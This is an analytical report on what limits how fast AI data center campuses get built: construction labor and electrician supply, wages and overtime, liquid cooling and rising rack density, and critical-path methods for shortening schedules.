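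A better unit is the worker-year, one person working for a year:

- 5,000 people for two years is 10,000 worker-years.
- Divided by 1.2 GW, that is about 8,300 worker-years per gigawatt.
- Completing 10 GW a year therefore takes about 83,000 people at a time.

At that rate, the same 83,000 people could build 100 GW in ten years by moving from one campus to the next. Building all of it within two years would require 417,000 people.

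The number of worker-years per gigawatt is uncertain. A crew of 5,000 is probably close to Abilene's peak, since a site needs fewer people during land clearing and while the last halls are being tested. If the average was 60 percent of that, a gigawatt takes 5,000 worker-years. But Abilene took 29 months from land clearing to its last building, and 5,000 people for that whole time would mean about 10,000 worker-years per gigawatt.

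| Worker-years per GW | People needed at 10 GW a year | At 20 GW a year | At 50 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| 8,300 | 83,000 | 167,000 | 417,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

If electricians make up a quarter to half of the crew, building 10 GW a year would occupy 21,000 to 42,000 of them in the middle row, or 2.5 to 5 percent of all US electricians. At 20 GW a year, the share would be 5 to 10 percent, which would be noticeable but manageable. At 50 GW a year, it would be 13 to 25 percent, and data centers would be taking very large numbers of electricians from other work.

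The number of extra workers needed depends more on how fast annual construction grows than on its total. Building a steady 10 GW a year requires no extra workers once the first crews are in place. However, Goldman Sachs expects about 13.6 GW to open in the United States in 2026, up from 8.5 GW in 2025. At 8,300 worker-years per gigawatt, raising annual construction by 5 GW requires about 42,000 more people, including 11,000 to 21,000 electricians. BLS projects that the total number of electricians will grow by only about 7,600 a year. Most of the additional electricians therefore have to come from other jobs, or existing electricians have to work more hours.

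Workers seem to be moving into nonresidential specialty trades. Contractors in these trades added 80,600 jobs in the year to November 2026, according to Osmonbekov, nearly twice the estimated increase in demand from data centers. Basu, quoted in Contractor Supply's *Nonresidential Construction Adds 28,800 Jobs in November* (2025), attributed at least part of an earlier increase to the "surging need for electricians" for data centers.

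### Whether wages point to a shortage

Economists expect employers who can't find enough workers to raise pay. Average hourly earnings in construction rose by 4.2 to 4.4 percent a year between May and September 2026, according to FRED's *Average Hourly Earnings of All Employees, Construction* (2026). An industry short of hundreds of thousands of people would probably have seen a larger increase.

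Pay has risen faster in the trades that data centers use than across all industries. Osmonbekov reports a KPMG analysis of federal pay data for electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists. In the 12 states with the most data center construction, their weekly pay rose by nearly 7 percent a year from early 2024 to early 2026, against about 4 percent for all industries nationwide. Across the country, pay at nonresidential electrical contractors was 6.7 percent higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, compared with 2.6 percent higher at residential ones. KPMG says the gap is the widest since at least 2000.

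Some of that gap may come from longer hours. At time and a half, one hour of overtime on top of a 40-hour week raises weekly pay by 3.75 percent. If electricians on large projects worked one more hour of overtime a week than the year before, that would explain most of the 4.1-point difference, provided that the national comparison also uses weekly pay. Longer hours are a sign of strong demand, but they don't show that employers are bidding up hourly wages.

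Gusto's *Skilled Trade Workers Are Earning More in America's AI Data Center Hotspots* reaches a similar conclusion from different data. The payroll company used records from more than 400,000 small and medium-sized businesses to compare seven construction and trade occupations in counties with and without a lot of AI data center construction. Tradespeople earned more in the hotspots. Businesses of this size don't usually build gigawatt campuses, so the finding suggests that higher pay is spreading to other local employers.

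It is less clear that data centers are taking workers from homebuilding. Residential trade contractors lost 27,800 jobs in the year to November 2026, about a third as many as nonresidential trade contractors gained. In September, an average of 47 percent of homebuilders reported shortages across nine trades. That is more than at any time in the boom of 2004 to 2006, even though builders now start about a quarter fewer homes than they did then. Both facts are consistent with data centers taking homebuilders' workers, but AGC's chief economist, Ken Simonson, told Osmonbekov that high mortgage rates and house prices explain most of the slump in homebuilding. Pay supports his view, since homebuilders raised it by 2.6 percent and would presumably have raised it more if they were competing to keep their electricians.

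Weak demand for other kinds of construction has made recruiting easier for data center developers. KPMG economist Maleyev (2026) found that construction activity was shrinking after adjusting for costs. Obando (2026), in *Construction's latest economic reports reveal less confidence despite more work*, reported slow demand outside data centers. In AGC's survey, 55 percent of firms had seen at least one other project canceled, postponed or scaled back in six months.

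Atlanta has both a shortage and a surplus of construction workers. It recently overtook Northern Virginia in data center construction, and Georgia firms complain of competition for skilled workers. Yet metropolitan Atlanta lost more construction jobs over the year than any other US metro area, according to Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). A carpenter laid off from an apartment project would need years of training to replace an electrician in a data hall. If spending on offices, factories and housing recovers before the AI boom ends, data centers will face much more competition for the workers that all these projects need.

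### Whether labor has delayed campuses

In AGC's survey, 42 percent of firms said a shortage of their own or their subcontractors' workers had delayed projects, down from 45 percent a year earlier. Worker shortages were still the most common cause of delays, followed by long waits for electrical equipment, at 29 percent. Goldman Sachs also lists labor and supplies as the most common causes of data center delays.

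There is much less evidence that labor shortages delayed the individual gigawatt campuses. The first cluster at Colossus 2 had to wait for turbines, and finished tents at Prometheus had no power. The companies at Denton blamed new hardware designs, permits and weather. Oracle has not explained why Abilene ran several months late, so labor could be part of the reason there. One likely reason for the difference is that AGC's survey covers mostly smaller firms and ordinary projects, which lose workers to the campuses. Maleyev wrote in KPMG's November report that data center developers can pay tradespeople more than other employers do and book crews in advance, according to Osmonbekov.

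A labor shortage could still be slowing some campuses without anyone recording a delay, because a contractor short of electricians may quote a later date.

### Overtime and the price of speed

In Kansas City, six-day weeks with overtime can push a tradesperson's annual pay well above $100,000, according to KCUR. Overtime alone could account for that, without a higher hourly rate. The median electrician earned $30.38 an hour in May 2025, or $63,190 a year at 2,080 hours. At the same rate, six ten-hour days a week, with time and a half after 40 hours, would pay about $106,000 over 50 weeks.

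The highest pay does suggest a real premium. IRMI says it is "not uncommon" for some skilled workers to receive more than $200,000 a year, including signing bonuses. On the same 60-hour schedule, earning $200,000 would take a base rate of about $57 an hour, nearly twice the median, though a large bonus would lower the rate needed.

Developers also pay for travel, meals and housing to bring people from other parts of the country, Simonson told Osmonbekov. Obando (2026) reports in *'It's about taking care of people'* that some contractors add other benefits on and off the site. Simonson called labor costs "a minor factor" beside the income from opening a data center quickly, and the arithmetic supports him. Paying 5,000 people $106,000 a year for two years costs about $1.06 billion, or 3 percent of the estimated cost of a gigawatt campus, before benefits and contractors' margins. Doubling everyone's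 pay for the whole project would add less than the $1.25 billion that Anthropic pays each month for computing at xAI's two campuses.

Long overtime is worse value than its wage cost suggests, because tired people work more slowly and make more mistakes. A 60-hour week provides 50 percent more hours than a 40-hour week but costs 75 percent more in wages. If output per hour falls by a fifth, the crew gets only 20 percent more done. If it falls by a third, the crew gets no more done than in a 40-hour week. Mistakes are especially hard to fix in electrical work, since a bad connection may not be found until engineers test the system under load, and crews then have to open up finished work. A developer would do better to save overtime for the last few weeks before a building opens, or to add a second shift if it can find the workers.

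Overtime can still help with recruiting, because many traveling workers choose jobs that offer more hours. A site that offers 40 hours a week may lose workers to one that offers 60, even when the extra hours add little to the work done.

### Immigration enforcement

About 35 percent of US construction craft workers were born abroad, roughly twice the share in the whole workforce, according to Simonson's analysis of 2024 census data in ACHR News. In Texas, where developers are building the Abilene, Shackelford and Milam campuses, the share is at least half. Even if most of these workers can legally work in the US, immigration raids or rumors of raids can empty a site for a time.

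In AGC's 2026 survey, 71 percent of firms said immigration enforcement had not affected them in the previous six months. Sixteen percent said their subcontractors had lost workers, 12 percent said workers had left or stayed away, and 6 percent reported a visit by immigration agents. Basu sees a larger effect in the national data. Texas Contractor reported that at the end of 2025, construction employment was falling but the industry's unemployment rate was not rising. People who lose jobs are normally counted as unemployed, so Basu concluded that some had probably left the workforce.

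An earlier wave of enforcement suggests that this kind of shortage can occur without raising wages. According to KPMG's analysis, counties affected between 2008 and 2013 built fewer homes, and prices of new homes of similar quality rose by 12 to 17 percent within three years, but construction wages did not rise, possibly because trades depend on each other. When a concrete crew disappears, the electricians scheduled to follow it have less work, and their employer has no reason to pay them more. Moderate wage growth is therefore weaker evidence against a shortage where enforcement is heavy.

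Electricians are probably less exposed than concrete or roofing crews, because most states require them to be licensed. But a campus needs all of these trades, and a missing foundation crew can delay every crew that follows.

### Training and prefabrication

Unions and contractors' associations sponsor most recognized apprenticeships, and some electrical contractors run their own programs. People with electrical experience from the military or construction can often finish sooner, and technical school graduates usually get credit for their classes. Recruiting from these two groups is the fastest way to increase the supply of trained electricians, since they already know part of the trade.

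In AGC's survey, 35 percent of contractors had started or increased spending on training in the past year, and 25 percent had added or expanded training on building sites. Nearly half were working more with high schools and colleges. But 83 percent of firms lose at least some new field workers within 90 days, most often because the job isn't what the workers expected. Keeping more of these recruits would add workers sooner than recruiting more beginners.

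Large training programs also carry a risk for the people who run them. At the electricians' local in Kansas City, the forecast of future work more than doubled in two years, and it could fall just as quickly. An apprentice who joins because of today's data centers will qualify in the early 2030s. If building has slowed by then, the union will have more members than jobs, so it has good reason to use traveling electricians for part of the boom. A developer that wants more apprentices could reduce this risk by promising work over several years and several campuses, which would cost little compared with the chips.

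Factory prefabrication reduces the number of people needed on site. Patel and Dean imagine factories shipping compute halls with the racks, cooling and power equipment already wired, so that crews only have to place and connect them. Factory workers would still have to do the wiring, but a factory can use less experienced people for repeated tasks and can be built wherever labor is available. If factories took over a quarter of the work, building 10 GW a year would need about 62,000 people on site instead of 83,000.

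## Liquid cooling and denser racks as a cause of delay

Crews cannot fit out a data hall until someone decides the rack density, meaning how much power each rack will draw. The density of racks from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, has risen more than fivefold since 2023, from a level that fans can cool to one that needs liquid cooling. A hall planned for one generation of chips may need new pipes, power lines and even floors before it can hold the next. So far, liquid cooling seems to have delayed projects most when developers switched to it partway through.

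### Rack density by chip generation

Nvidia (2023) recommended putting four of its H100 servers in each fan-cooled rack. Each server held eight chips and drew up to 10.2 kW, so a full rack drew up to 40.8 kW. The next rack, the GB200, holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kW, according to Nvidia's *Hardware*. Companies that build or use the rack give slightly higher figures. Supermicro's data sheet, *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72*, gives 125 to 135 kW, and Meta (2025) gives about 140 kW. Most data centers provide only 12 to 20 kW per rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*.

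The GB300 rack required few changes to the building. Like the GB200, it has up to eight power shelves, the units that convert electricity for the chips. Each GB200 shelf supplies 33 kW and half of the shelves are spares, so the rack can draw up to 132 kW. If the GB300 uses the same shelves, it has the same limit.

Vera Rubin, the current generation, is a much bigger step in rack power. Nvidia tells designers to plan for up to 227 kW per rack, though actual use is often lower. By July 2026 these racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (Mitchell, 2026).

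The rack after that, called Kyber, is harder to plan for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* described a 2025 mockup of a rack that would draw up to 600 kW and ship in late 2027. But the version Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to have half as many chips. Glenn Lockwood, who publishes notes on AI hardware, thinks it may now be a 300 kW rack.

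| Generation | Chips per rack | Power per rack | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | 40.8 kW | Air |
| GB200 | 72 | 120 to 140 kW | Liquid for the main chips, air for the rest |
| GB300 | 72 | About 132 kW, if its power shelves match the GB200's | Liquid for the main chips, air for the rest |
| Vera Rubin | 72 | Up to 227 kW | Liquid only |
| Kyber (planned) | 576 in the 2025 design | 600 kW, perhaps now 300 kW | Liquid |

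Fitting more chips into each rack explains a little under half of the increase in rack power from H100 to Vera Rubin. The number of chips per rack rose by a factor of 2.25, and rack power per chip rose by a factor of about 2.5, from 1.3 to 3.2 kW.

### How heat leaves the rack

In a liquid-cooled hall, heat passes through five stages:

1. Coolant flows through a metal plate on each chip. In Nvidia's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, the coolant is three-quarters water and one-quarter propylene glycol. It enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C.
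2. Manifolds, the pipes that run up and down the rack, supply coolant to every tray of chips and collect it again once it is warm.
3. A coolant distribution unit (CDU) pumps the coolant around the rack loop and passes its heat to a separate loop of facility water. The two liquids don't mix, which keeps dirt in the building's pipes away from the chips.
4. The facility loop carries the heat to equipment outside the hall.
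5. A dry cooler, chiller or cooling tower releases the heat outdoors. A dry cooler blows outside air over coils, so it works only when the air is cooler than the water. A chiller works like a refrigerator and can cool water below the outdoor temperature. A cooling tower evaporates water, usually to carry away a chiller's heat.

Unlike Vera Rubin racks, which have no fans, GB200 racks still use fans to cool their network and storage parts, so a GB200 hall needs air cooling as well as liquid cooling. If a tenth of a 130 kW rack's heat goes into the air, that is 13 kW, more than the total heat from an ordinary 10 kW rack.

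Engineers calculate the coolant flow a rack needs by dividing its heat output by the coolant's specific heat and temperature rise. A kilogram of water absorbs about 4,186 joules for each degree Celsius it warms, so a 130 kW rack with a 10-degree rise needs 130,000 ÷ (4,186 × 10), or about 3.1 kilograms of water a second (about 186 liters a minute). With glycol in the coolant, the rack needs a few percent more flow because the mixture holds less heat.

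At the same temperature rise, a 227 kW rack needs 325 liters a minute and a 600 kW rack about 860. Letting the water warm by 20 degrees would halve these flows, but the chips at the end of the loop would run hotter.

Fans are no longer enough to cool dense racks. Nvidia's H100 guide calls for at least 4.4 cubic meters of air a minute for every kilowatt. A 130 kW rack would therefore need at least 578 cubic meters a minute, about 3,100 times the volume of water needed to remove the same heat.

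Denser racks mostly affect the equipment inside the hall. A hall with 100 MW of computers gives off 100 MW of heat whether it holds 770 racks at 130 kW or 440 at 227 kW, so the chillers outside can stay the same size. But each denser rack needs 75 percent more coolant and power, which can mean larger branch pipes, valves, coolant distribution units and electrical feeds. If the developer learns of the change after fit-out, crews have to tear out finished work, whereas earlier the developer could have just revised the drawings.

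### Where projects lose time

A hall designed for air cooling has no facility water loop, and adding one means routing large pipes through a building already full of ducts and cable trays. Meta avoided this in its older data centers by surrounding the new racks with cooling racks that release the heat into the room's air. Two racks hold 72 chips, and four more cool them. The 140 kW load averages 23 kW across the six rack positions, which is close to what an ordinary hall can handle. Supermicro sells a similar product that needs no facility water. This method saves construction time but uses two-thirds of the floor space for cooling, so it suits a few racks in an old hall better than a new campus.

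Equipment orders are the next risk. A building with 103 MW of IT power, like one at Abilene, would need more than 400 of Supermicro's 250 kW coolant distribution units, or fewer larger ones. If rack density changes after the order, the developer may have the wrong units. SemiAnalysis also listed the supply of water-cooling parts among the problems that slowed the GB200.

Pipework adds tasks that an air-cooled hall largely avoids. Welders join the pipes, and crews flush them through filters until no metal or weld residue comes out, since small particles can clog the narrow channels in the plates that cool the chips. Crews then pressurize the loop and check whether the pressure drops. If the loop leaks, they have to drain the pipe, repair the weld, and flush and test again. Developers rarely publish how long these steps take, so there is no good average for the delay.

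The weight of denser racks can rule out a building. A GB200 rack weighs 1.5 tons, according to a press report cited by DIGITIMES, while four H100 servers weigh a little over half a ton without the cabinet. Meta had to design a new tug to move its heaviest racks, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. A concrete slab on the ground can usually carry such loads, but a raised floor or an upper story may need reinforcement.

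Liquid cooling also makes commissioning harder. Before installing billions of dollars' worth of chips, engineers test the cooling with load banks, large electric heaters that stand in for the computers. In a liquid-cooled hall, these have to heat the coolant as well as the air, so that engineers can test pumps, CDUs and outdoor equipment together. A full test takes as much electricity as the computers would use, so a late power supply delays the cooling test too.

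Satellite images show little of this work, although chillers are a useful sign of progress. For example, nobody outside Microsoft knows how much of the long wait between finished cooling units and first operation at Fairwater Wisconsin was spent on pipes and testing.

### Meta's pause and redesign

Meta stopped work on several data centers in December 2022 because it no longer wanted to build them as designed. It dropped its main contractor in Odense, Denmark, four months after hiring it, according to DCD's *After Meta cancels Odense data center expansion, other projects are being rescoped*. The company was reworking some of the 11 projects it had under development and had not finished the new design. GlobeSt's *Meta Pauses Data Center Builds in Texas, Alabama* (2022) lists a 900,000-square-foot data center in Temple, Texas, and a 2.5-million-square-foot campus in Huntsville, Alabama, among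 the halted projects. Data Centre Magazine (2026) later reported that a dozen sites were affected.

The pause cost Meta $1.34 billion in written-off data center work, according to *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

Meta probably had other reasons for the pause besides cooling. It had just announced 11,000 layoffs and was cutting costs elsewhere, although it denied pausing to save money. But its explanation fits the design that followed. Data Center Frontier's *Meta Plans Shift to Liquid Cooling in AI-Centric Data Center Redesign* cited a Reuters report in April 2023 that the new buildings would use much more liquid cooling.

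Meta broke ground on the first of its redesigned data centers at the Temple site in 2023, so the pause there lasted at most a year. Alan Duong, Meta's head of data center engineering, described the design in DCD's *How Meta redesigned its data centers for the AI era*. Liquid at 30°C would cool the AI chips and air would cool the ordinary servers, which then made up 95 percent of Meta's equipment. Duong acknowledged that building for both cost more, but he did not want to rely entirely on a forecast of AI demand.

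Meta also projected that the new design would be 31 percent cheaper and take half as long to build, partly because it removed several layers of electrical equipment between the transformer and the racks. Duong expected some capacity to arrive at about the time Meta had first planned. That would be possible if the old design took two years to build, because a one-year pause followed by a one-year build would finish on the same date. But Meta had not yet built a data center with the new design when it made these projections.

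Meta's later record is mixed. It cleared land for the first two Prometheus buildings eight months before the pause, and they took 42 months to open. The redesign might explain part of that time, though DCD doesn't list the two buildings among the reworked projects.

### Leaks and overheating in the first GB200 racks

The GB200 was the first rack of its kind that most large customers tried to install, and early units had problems. DCD's *Nvidia redesigns 72-GPU AI server racks after Blackwell GPUs overheat* cites a late 2024 report by The Information that the chips overheated when linked in groups of 72 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the rack several times. TweakTown's *NVIDIA Blackwell AI servers* relays a later report of overheating and faulty connections between chips in the first large shipments. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had reportedly cut their orders.

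SemiAnalysis thought the reports of overheating in Nvidia's Blackwell racks were exaggerated. Its chief analyst, Dylan Patel, said Nvidia had already dealt with most of the cooling faults, and the firm called the suppliers' rework "minor," according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Blackwell AI GPU overheating issues are seemingly overhyped*. The firm was too optimistic about the rack as a whole, since shipments ran late. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Foxconn, Dell and other suppliers had solved the problems and were increasing production, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. Because the report listed software bugs and poor connections between chips alongside leaks and overheating, it is impossible to say how much of the delay came from cooling.

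Nvidia was more cautious with the GB300, returning to the GB200's circuit-board layout so that customers could install the racks sooner, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA suppliers solve AI rack issues*. Vera Rubin seems to have started more smoothly despite its higher density. It brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Sales that high make a serious cooling fault unlikely, but they don't rule out leaks at individual sites.

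Problems with the GB200 delayed rack deliveries, but late racks delay a campus only if the building is ready before they arrive. At Abilene, the first racks arrived in June 2025, when crews had just put the first building's chillers in place, so late racks probably caused little delay there. But the company building CoreWeave's data center at Denton blamed part of its delay on design changes for new Nvidia hardware.

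### Buildings that take two years and chips that change every year

Nvidia now releases a new rack about once a year, while a large campus takes two years or more to build. Crews cleared the land at Abilene in May 2024, two months after Nvidia announced the GB200. By the time the last building opened in November 2026, customers were installing Vera Rubin racks, which could draw almost twice as much power as GB200 racks.

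A developer can avoid a redesign by keeping the racks it first planned for. The building then opens on time, but with older chips that do less work per megawatt. Switching to the new generation of racks risks delaying the opening, especially if crews have already laid the cooling pipes.

Designing for the densest rack on the roadmap is risky too, because roadmaps change. SemiAnalysis believes a faulty circuit board has delayed Nvidia's Kyber rack to 2028 (James, 2026, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*), but Nvidia denies any change of plan (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A developer who built for 600 kW racks in 2027 might have to fill the hall with much less dense ones.

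Meta's flexible design shows how quickly the power demand of new racks can outgrow a data center's spare capacity. In 2023 Duong was considering a maximum of 400 to 500 kW for a whole row of racks, up to nine times the power of the company's existing rows. That is enough for three or four GB200 racks or one or two Vera Rubin racks, but not for a single Kyber rack of the kind Nvidia showed less than two years later. Meta also planned the buildings to allow refits, since it expected them to last 20 to 30 years or more.

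Nvidia advises designers to size the pipes and wiring near each rack for its highest power setting, but the main water loop for a lower, more efficient setting, because the racks rarely all peak at once. It also advises them to reserve space, power and cooling for the full number of racks from the start, but to install only the racks the first customers need. This costs more at first but keeps crews from reopening finished halls later.

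The electrical system needs similar room to grow. In today's racks, thick copper bars carry power at 54 volts, and above about 200 kW the power equipment takes up too much space. Nvidia wants to bring direct current to the rack at 800 volts, using one design for racks from 100 kW to more than 1 MW. It says the higher voltage lets the same conductor carry 85 percent more power. A developer could then change racks without replacing the building's main power lines. But few electricians have worked with such systems, and Nvidia lists safety, standards and training as unsolved problems.

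### Evidence that cooling need not delay a campus

Amazon's New Carlisle campus passed a gigawatt without liquid cooling. Epoch AI reports that Amazon cools it directly with air, as it does many of its data centers. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt a few months faster than Abilene, which is liquid-cooled, but Colossus 2, which depends on chillers, was faster than both. This small sample shows no sign that the type of cooling determines how quickly a campus reaches a gigawatt.

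Air cooling doesn't eliminate all the late work. For two New Carlisle buildings, Epoch added four months to its usual allowance because of commissioning and unfinished cooling units nearby. Amazon can use air cooling only because its own Trainium2 chips allow it. The next 14 buildings are due to hold the newer Trainium3, so the campus may not be able to use the same cooling system throughout.

Older, less dense chips can go into existing buildings quickly. Meta emptied five working data centers and turned them into one cluster of 129,000 H100s in months. It could not have done the same with GB200 racks without using most of the floor space for cooling.

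Warmer coolant makes some cooling equipment unnecessary. If water can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler can handle the heat in most weather, and a site in a cool climate may need no chillers. Nvidia estimates that this saves about 2.6 million gallons of water per megawatt a year compared with cooling towers, or 2.6 billion gallons for a gigawatt. Using less water could also help a project win local approval, since water was a central issue at Project Blue near Tucson.

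Nvidia's accounts differ on how often data centers in hot places need chillers. Its cooling director, Ali Heydari, said some climates might need them for "maybe 1% of the year," or three or four days. According to its planning guide, a site in Arizona may need extra cooling for much of the year, with chillers in the hottest weather. The difference matters a great deal for electricity bills but less for the schedule, because even a chiller that runs three days a year has to be delivered, installed and tested before the first summer. Sites that need no chillers therefore save the most time.

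Standard modules shorten the design work in any climate. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes a 5 MW block of 1,152 chips in 16 racks, with everything from the cold plates on the chips to the cooling towers sized for 227 kW per rack. A gigawatt would take 200 of these blocks. Repeating one design lets engineers find its faults in the first few blocks and developers order parts in bulk before the halls are ready. Supermicro, which sells the blocks, gives no build times for them, and crews still have to join, flush and test the pipes on site.

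Developers who planned for liquid cooling from the start have tended to wait longer for power than for cooling. At Colossus 2, for example, the chillers were in place before xAI had connected all the turbines.

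## Methods for building faster and what each one saves

The same method can save ten months on one project and nothing on another, depending on which chain of tasks takes longest. If power arrives last, finishing the cooling or the walls early does not open the campus any sooner.

### A critical-path calculation

Suppose a developer needs 10 months for permits before any other work can start. Building and fitting out the shell then takes 14 months, while the power supply takes 24 months in parallel. The campus opens after 10 + 24 = 34 months, and the finished building stands idle for the last 10.

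| Change | Permits | Shell and fit-out | Power | Months to opening | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 24 | 34 | – |
| Faster shell and fit-out | 10 | 6 | 24 | 34 | 0 |
| Faster power | 10 | 14 | 12 | 24 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 12 |
| Faster permits only | 5 | 14 | 24 | 29 | 5 |

Shortening work on the building shell to 6 months saves no time by itself, because power still arrives in month 34. Shortening the power work by 12 months saves only 10, because the shell then finishes last. Making both changes saves 2 more months, for a total of 12. Each month cut from permitting shortens the project by a month, as long as all other work has to wait for the permits.

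Six of Meta's fabric-covered halls at Prometheus are an example of the second row. They looked complete in August 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect their power plant until the third quarter of 2028.

### The methods side by side

These savings can't simply be added up, since a month counts only if it comes off the longest chain.

| Method | Step it shortens | Best estimate of the saving | Can developers repeat it? |
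|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing a building | Earthwork and shell | Up to 6 or 7 months | Once per building |
| Fabric-covered halls | Shell | At least 1.5 months against Abilene's first shell, which is far larger | Yes |
| Factory-built modules | Fit-out | No timed record | Yes, and faster with practice |
| One repeated design | Design, ordering, construction | Unclear | Until the hardware changes |
| Building before the design is finished | Wait for drawings | The overlap, minus any rework | Yes, with the same risk each time |
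| Ordering before choosing a site | Wait for equipment | About 24 weeks for an average transformer | Yes, if the equipment suits several sites |
| Overtime or a second shift | Work limited by labor | 14 to 35 percent more work from a 60-hour week, about 70 percent more from a second shift | While workers are available |
| Opening building by building | Time to first operation | 13 months at Abilene | Yes |
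| No backup generators | Generator orders and permits | Nothing to several months | Where users can accept outages |
| Spare grid capacity or quick approvals | Power and permits | Possibly years | Until the capacity runs out or the rules change |

### Existing buildings

Colossus 2 started in a warehouse and reached first operation about eight months faster than Abilene. The warehouse probably explains only part of that gap, because Abilene's first shell took six to seven months from land clearing and a ready-made one could have saved no more than that. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* made the gap look larger by describing 200 MW as "up and running" after six months. The analysis behind that figure had counted cooling equipment, and Epoch dates first operation to the following month.

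The best record from an owner is Meta's conversion of five working data centers, within months, to hold 129,000 H100 chips. That is about 26,000 chips per building, or 36 MW of IT power at Colossus 1's power per chip. With Epoch's lower overhead factor of 1.2, facility power would be about 43 MW per building. A gigawatt would therefore take about 23 such buildings, and the owner would lose whatever they were already running.

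### Fabric-covered halls

Meta's data center tents have an aluminum frame covered in waterproof fabric. Mark Zuckerberg said he wanted an alternative to concrete buildings that take four years to build, according to Fast Company Middle East. Meta's head of data centers, Rachel Peterson, promised new data centers in "months—not years," according to Data Centre Magazine (2026). These are Meta's own claims, and the time saved depends on which conventional build the tents are compared with. The usual build time is 18 to 24 months, according to the same magazine, but Meta's conventional data center in Kansas City took about three years, from its launch in 2022 to August 2025, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* (2025).

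Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* estimates that tents halved the build time at New Albany, where the first five buildings had taken two to three years. Based on city permits, it dates the start of work on five tents to April–June 2026. That must be a mistake, probably for 2025, because several tents already had roofs in January 2026. If those permits were for the southern tents, the first four of those tents took 11 to 17 months to start running, which fits Cleanview's estimate.

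The images show that one northern tent had a roof by October 14, 2025, at most four and a half months after land clearing began. That is at least a month and a half faster than Abilene's first shell, but the tent is much smaller. Cleanview puts each tent at about 125,000 square feet. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build* gives Abilene roughly 4 million square feet of buildings, or 500,000 for each of its eight halls. It also takes about four tents to hold the IT power of one Abilene building. With tents, Meta has clearly built faster than it did before, but not yet faster than the fastest conventional builders.

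### Factory-built modules and repeated designs

Factory-built modules let workers wire and test power and cooling equipment while site crews are still pouring foundations. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) reports that Meta's tents use such modules but doesn't say how many months they save. Companies that sell modules have an interest in claiming large savings, and no owner or builder is known to have published a timed comparison. If modules removed a quarter of the work from an eight-month fit-out, they would save at most about two months.

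Like vendors of prefabricated modules, Hanna (2004), in *Schedule Compression Effects on Labor Productivity*, recommends assembling parts in a shop because workers there avoid bad weather, crowded sites and interference from other trades. But the developer has to settle the design early, and a design fault can end up in every module. A factory that keeps making the same module can correct such faults and get faster, whereas each old warehouse a developer converts brings new problems.

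Meta usually builds five or more identical buildings at a site. Repetition should save design time and let crews learn, but the best evidence of learning that comes with dates is from its tents. The first five northern tents had roofs within seven and a half months of land clearing. Work on the next seven began between mid-January and mid-March 2026, and five of them had roofs by May 18, two to four months later. Meta may already have prepared some of that land, so practice might not explain the whole improvement.

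Changes in hardware limit how long a developer can reuse a design. Meta says it has to handle five or six kinds of hardware a year, and that hardware makers struggle to know which rack or power specifications to design for. It wants common standards for both.

### Building before the design is finished

Fast-tracking means starting construction before the drawings are complete. If crews start foundations three months before the design is finished, the project can save up to three months. But designers then have to work from incomplete data to keep construction moving, according to the Construction Industry Institute's *Best Practices for Design in Fast-Track Projects* (2008).

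Suppose fast-tracking saves three months by overlapping design and construction, but carries a 30 percent chance of a design change that causes two months of rework. The expected loss is 0.6 months, so the overlap still saves 2.4 months on average. If both the chance and the length of rework double, the average saving falls to 0.6 months. Fast-tracking is therefore likely to save time on earthwork and standard shells, but it is risky for cooling pipes when the developer hasn't chosen the racks.

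Late changes can also add a lot of labor. Hanna describes an Oregon ventilation job budgeted at 28,938 labor hours that took 56,822 after many changes during construction. The owner allowed nine more weeks, which wasn't enough, so the contractor added workers, overtime and a second shift. Some of the extra hours went into new work rather than rework, and the original estimate may have been too low.

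### Ordering equipment before choosing a site

Ordering transformers, turbines and switchgear early shortens the time a project waits for them, until no wait remains. For an average transformer, that means ordering 24 weeks before groundbreaking, and ordering even earlier only protects against late delivery.

The time saved by ordering equipment early is calculated rather than observed, because no dated comparison of projects with and without early orders is available. The developer has to pay deposits before it has land or permits, and the equipment may not match the voltage or layout of the site it chooses. Ordering early is much riskier for a company with only one planned campus, because a company with several can send a transformer to whichever one is ready first.

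### Overtime, crowding and second shifts

Hanna collected records from sheet metal contractors, who install air ducts, and compared each job's hours with the contractor's estimate. Hanna then used a statistical model to relate the excess hours to overtime, crowding and shift work. The table below applies the results to a crew that earns time and a half for overtime, with an ordinary 40-hour week set at 100.

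| Schedule | Hours worked | Productivity loss | Work done | Wages per unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 40-hour shift | 100 | – | 100 | 1.00 |
| One 50-hour shift | 125 | 15% | 106 | 1.30 |
| One 60-hour shift | 150 | 24% | 114 | 1.53 |
| Two 40-hour shifts | 200 | 14% | 172 | 1.16, before any night premium |

A second shift gets far more done than overtime, at a lower cost per unit of work, but it needs twice as many workers, which is a serious obstacle where electricians are scarce. If labor were the limiting factor throughout the 14-month shell and fit-out chain in the earlier example, 60-hour weeks would shorten it to about 12 months and a second shift to about 8. Neither would open that campus sooner, because the power supply would still take 24 months.

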